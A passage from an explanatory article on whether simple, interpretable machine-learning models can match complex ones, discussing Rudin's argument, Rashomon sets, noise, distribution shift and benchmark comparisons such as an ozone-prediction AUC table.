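| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

Each person chose once for each dataset, so the percentages are based on only 28 and 40 choices. These choices were stated preferences, not real decisions.

The directions-only form was rated easier than the scorecard or tally and lost less accuracy. However, respondents saw only a sentence predicting default when total interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on. The accuracy was measured on a formula that multiplies and divides the actual values. A reader with only the sentence can't tell what to predict when four of the seven conditions hold, so they couldn't match the formula's accuracy. The scorecard and tally are less accurate, but a reader who knows the cut-offs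 can apply them exactly.

### The case that simple, accurate models exist

Rudin objects to treating results like these as evidence of a general trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. She argues that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model, but a real project would look for the best simple model instead. Lumadjeng and colleagues tried a version of that search by limiting the number of features during training. The resulting equations were slightly more accurate than the pruned ones on all four datasets, and on three of them the two sets of equations used the same features.

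Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, where simple classifiers often perform about as well as complex ones after careful data preparation. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial model with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes is equally accurate. Using fewer inputs also reduces clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 percent chance of a typing error, 73 percent of forms will contain at least one.

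She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) give a theoretical argument for why such models might be common. They consider all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's, which they call the Rashomon set. If this set is large, it is more likely to include a model with another desirable property, such as being sparse or monotone.

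Suppose 1 percent of the 100,000 models in a class are nearly as good as the best. If 526 of the models are simple, and they are scattered at random through the class, the chance that at least one simple model is nearly as good as the best is over 99 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the models are that good, about ten times as many simple models are needed for the same chance.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample, so they prove a second result under two other conditions. The first is that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. The second is that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it. The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because a simple model close to a good one will usually be good too. The researchers admit that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. "Simple" here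 means belonging to a smaller class of models, and these models need not be readable.

They ran five learning methods on 38 datasets and estimated what share of decision trees with a depth of seven came within 5 percentage points of the lowest error any method achieved. On the datasets where this share was largest, all five methods performed similarly, including the simpler ones. They suggest that analysts can use this as an easy test and look for a simple model when several standard methods do about equally well.

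But even the largest shares were only about one tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰. If good models were equally rare among simple models, a class would need roughly 10³⁹ models to be likely to contain a good one, and there are only 161,051 of the five-feature scorecards described earlier. The random-draw argument therefore can't explain why simple models did well on these datasets. A margin of 5 percentage points is also large for a lender, since it could mean 500 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants.

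### Noise and changing conditions

Good models may be more common in simple classes than in complex ones. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tested this on 19 datasets, using trees of depth one to seven and linear models with one to four features. The share of good models fell as the classes became more complex. However, they judged each model against the best one in its own class, so a class of equally poor models would also have a high share.

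They therefore combine this finding with an argument about noise in the outcomes. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that application forms don't record. Noise makes a flexible model's performance on past cases a worse guide to its performance on new ones. An analyst who checks her models on separate data notices this and chooses a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform nearly as well as the best model in the class.

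Noise also narrows the gaps between models' error rates, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. For example, if two models had error rates of 10 and 15 percent, reversing a fifth of the outcomes at random would raise those rates to 26 and 29 percent, shrinking the gap from 5 points to 3.

The experiments fit this account. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, the tree depth that performed best on separate data decreased. On 12 datasets, the number of nearly optimal trees generally rose as they reversed more of the outcomes, up to 25 percent. Semenova and colleagues note that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments. Noise hides a complicated pattern without making it simple, so an analyst with enough data may still find it.

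A simpler model can even be more accurate if conditions change after training. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, compare a linear model with a flexible one that has also learned a curved pattern. Suppose both are trained on data from one hospital and used in a second, where the linear part of the relationship is the same but the curved part is only c times as strong. The linear model's squared error from ignoring the curve is proportional to c², and the flexible model's squared error from overstating it is proportional to (1 − c)², so the linear model predicts better whenever c is below one half.

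This is a mathematical result about an idealized case. Lin and colleagues note that leaving out the curved pattern reduces accuracy if that pattern is stable, and that a linear model gives no protection if the part that changes is itself linear. They also point out that finding many equally accurate models in one setting doesn't show that the simplest will do best in another.

### Kinds of data where simplicity was cheap or costly

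*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 types of interpretable model on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes/no outcome. For numerical outcomes, the form of the model mattered a great deal. Explainable boosting machines, which are generalized additive models that can include some interactions, ranked first. Linear models were among the worst, especially when the relationships were strongly curved. When a single feature was highly correlated with the outcome, all the methods did about equally well.

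Symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation instead of assuming a straight line, did not perform significantly worse than explainable boosting machines in a direct comparison. It did relatively worse on larger datasets, where its equations stayed very small. The researchers suspect that the method penalized length too heavily to capture the finer patterns that more data can reveal.

For yes/no outcomes, the results of most methods overlapped too much to rank them clearly. The overlap remained when the researchers scored the predicted probabilities instead of using the main accuracy measure, which counted only final yes/no answers. They also couldn't predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best on it, though they often could for numerical outcomes.

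Lasso regression used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression and performed about as well. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree produced trees that were much smaller than those from the standard method and almost as accurate, but it took about a hundred times as long to train.

These results fit Rudin's claim better for yes/no predictions than for numerical ones, but they don't test it fully. The benchmark includes no unrestricted complex models, so it can't measure how much accuracy people lose by using an interpretable one. The bicycle data from the earlier user study, which have a numerical outcome, show that this loss can be large.

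Schneider and colleagues did include a complex competitor. Their software searches for models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and the three kinds of simplicity they measure. They compared these models with those from other methods on 20 yes/no tasks. One was to predict days with high ozone levels from 72 features, mostly weather measurements. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy measured as AUC from 0 to 1. As before, a feature counts as non-monotone unless it is guaranteed to be monotone.

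| Model | Features used | Pairs that interact | Non-monotone features | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.802 |
| Found by the search | 6 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.872 |
| Found by the search | 5 | 0% | 1 | 0.878 |
| Found by the search | 31 | 15% | 31 | 0.906 |
| Linear model (elastic net) | 57 | 0% | 0 | 0.894 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 72 | 0.8% | 72 | 0.902 |
| XGBoost (many trees added together) | 72 | 100% | 72 | 0.915 |

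Going from one feature to five raised the AUC by 0.076. Using all 72, with every possible interaction, added only another 0.037. Whether this second gain justifies the extra complexity depends on how serious it is to miss an ozone day. The figures come from a single test on about 845 days, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

In 40 percent of runs across all 20 tasks, the search found a model at least as good as XGBoost on accuracy and all three kinds of simplicity, and better on at least one of them. In those runs, simplifying caused no measured loss of accuracy. The 40 percent figure is somewhat overstated, because the final test included a set of models from the search but only one from XGBoost. With more attempts, a simple model is more likely to match XGBoost by luck.

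A simplification that loses little accuracy may still leave a model too large for a person to read. On the *philippine* task, which has 308 features, the most accurate models from the search had an average AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.864 for XGBoost. They used about 90 features (29 percent) and about 5,200 interacting pairs (11 percent of those possible).
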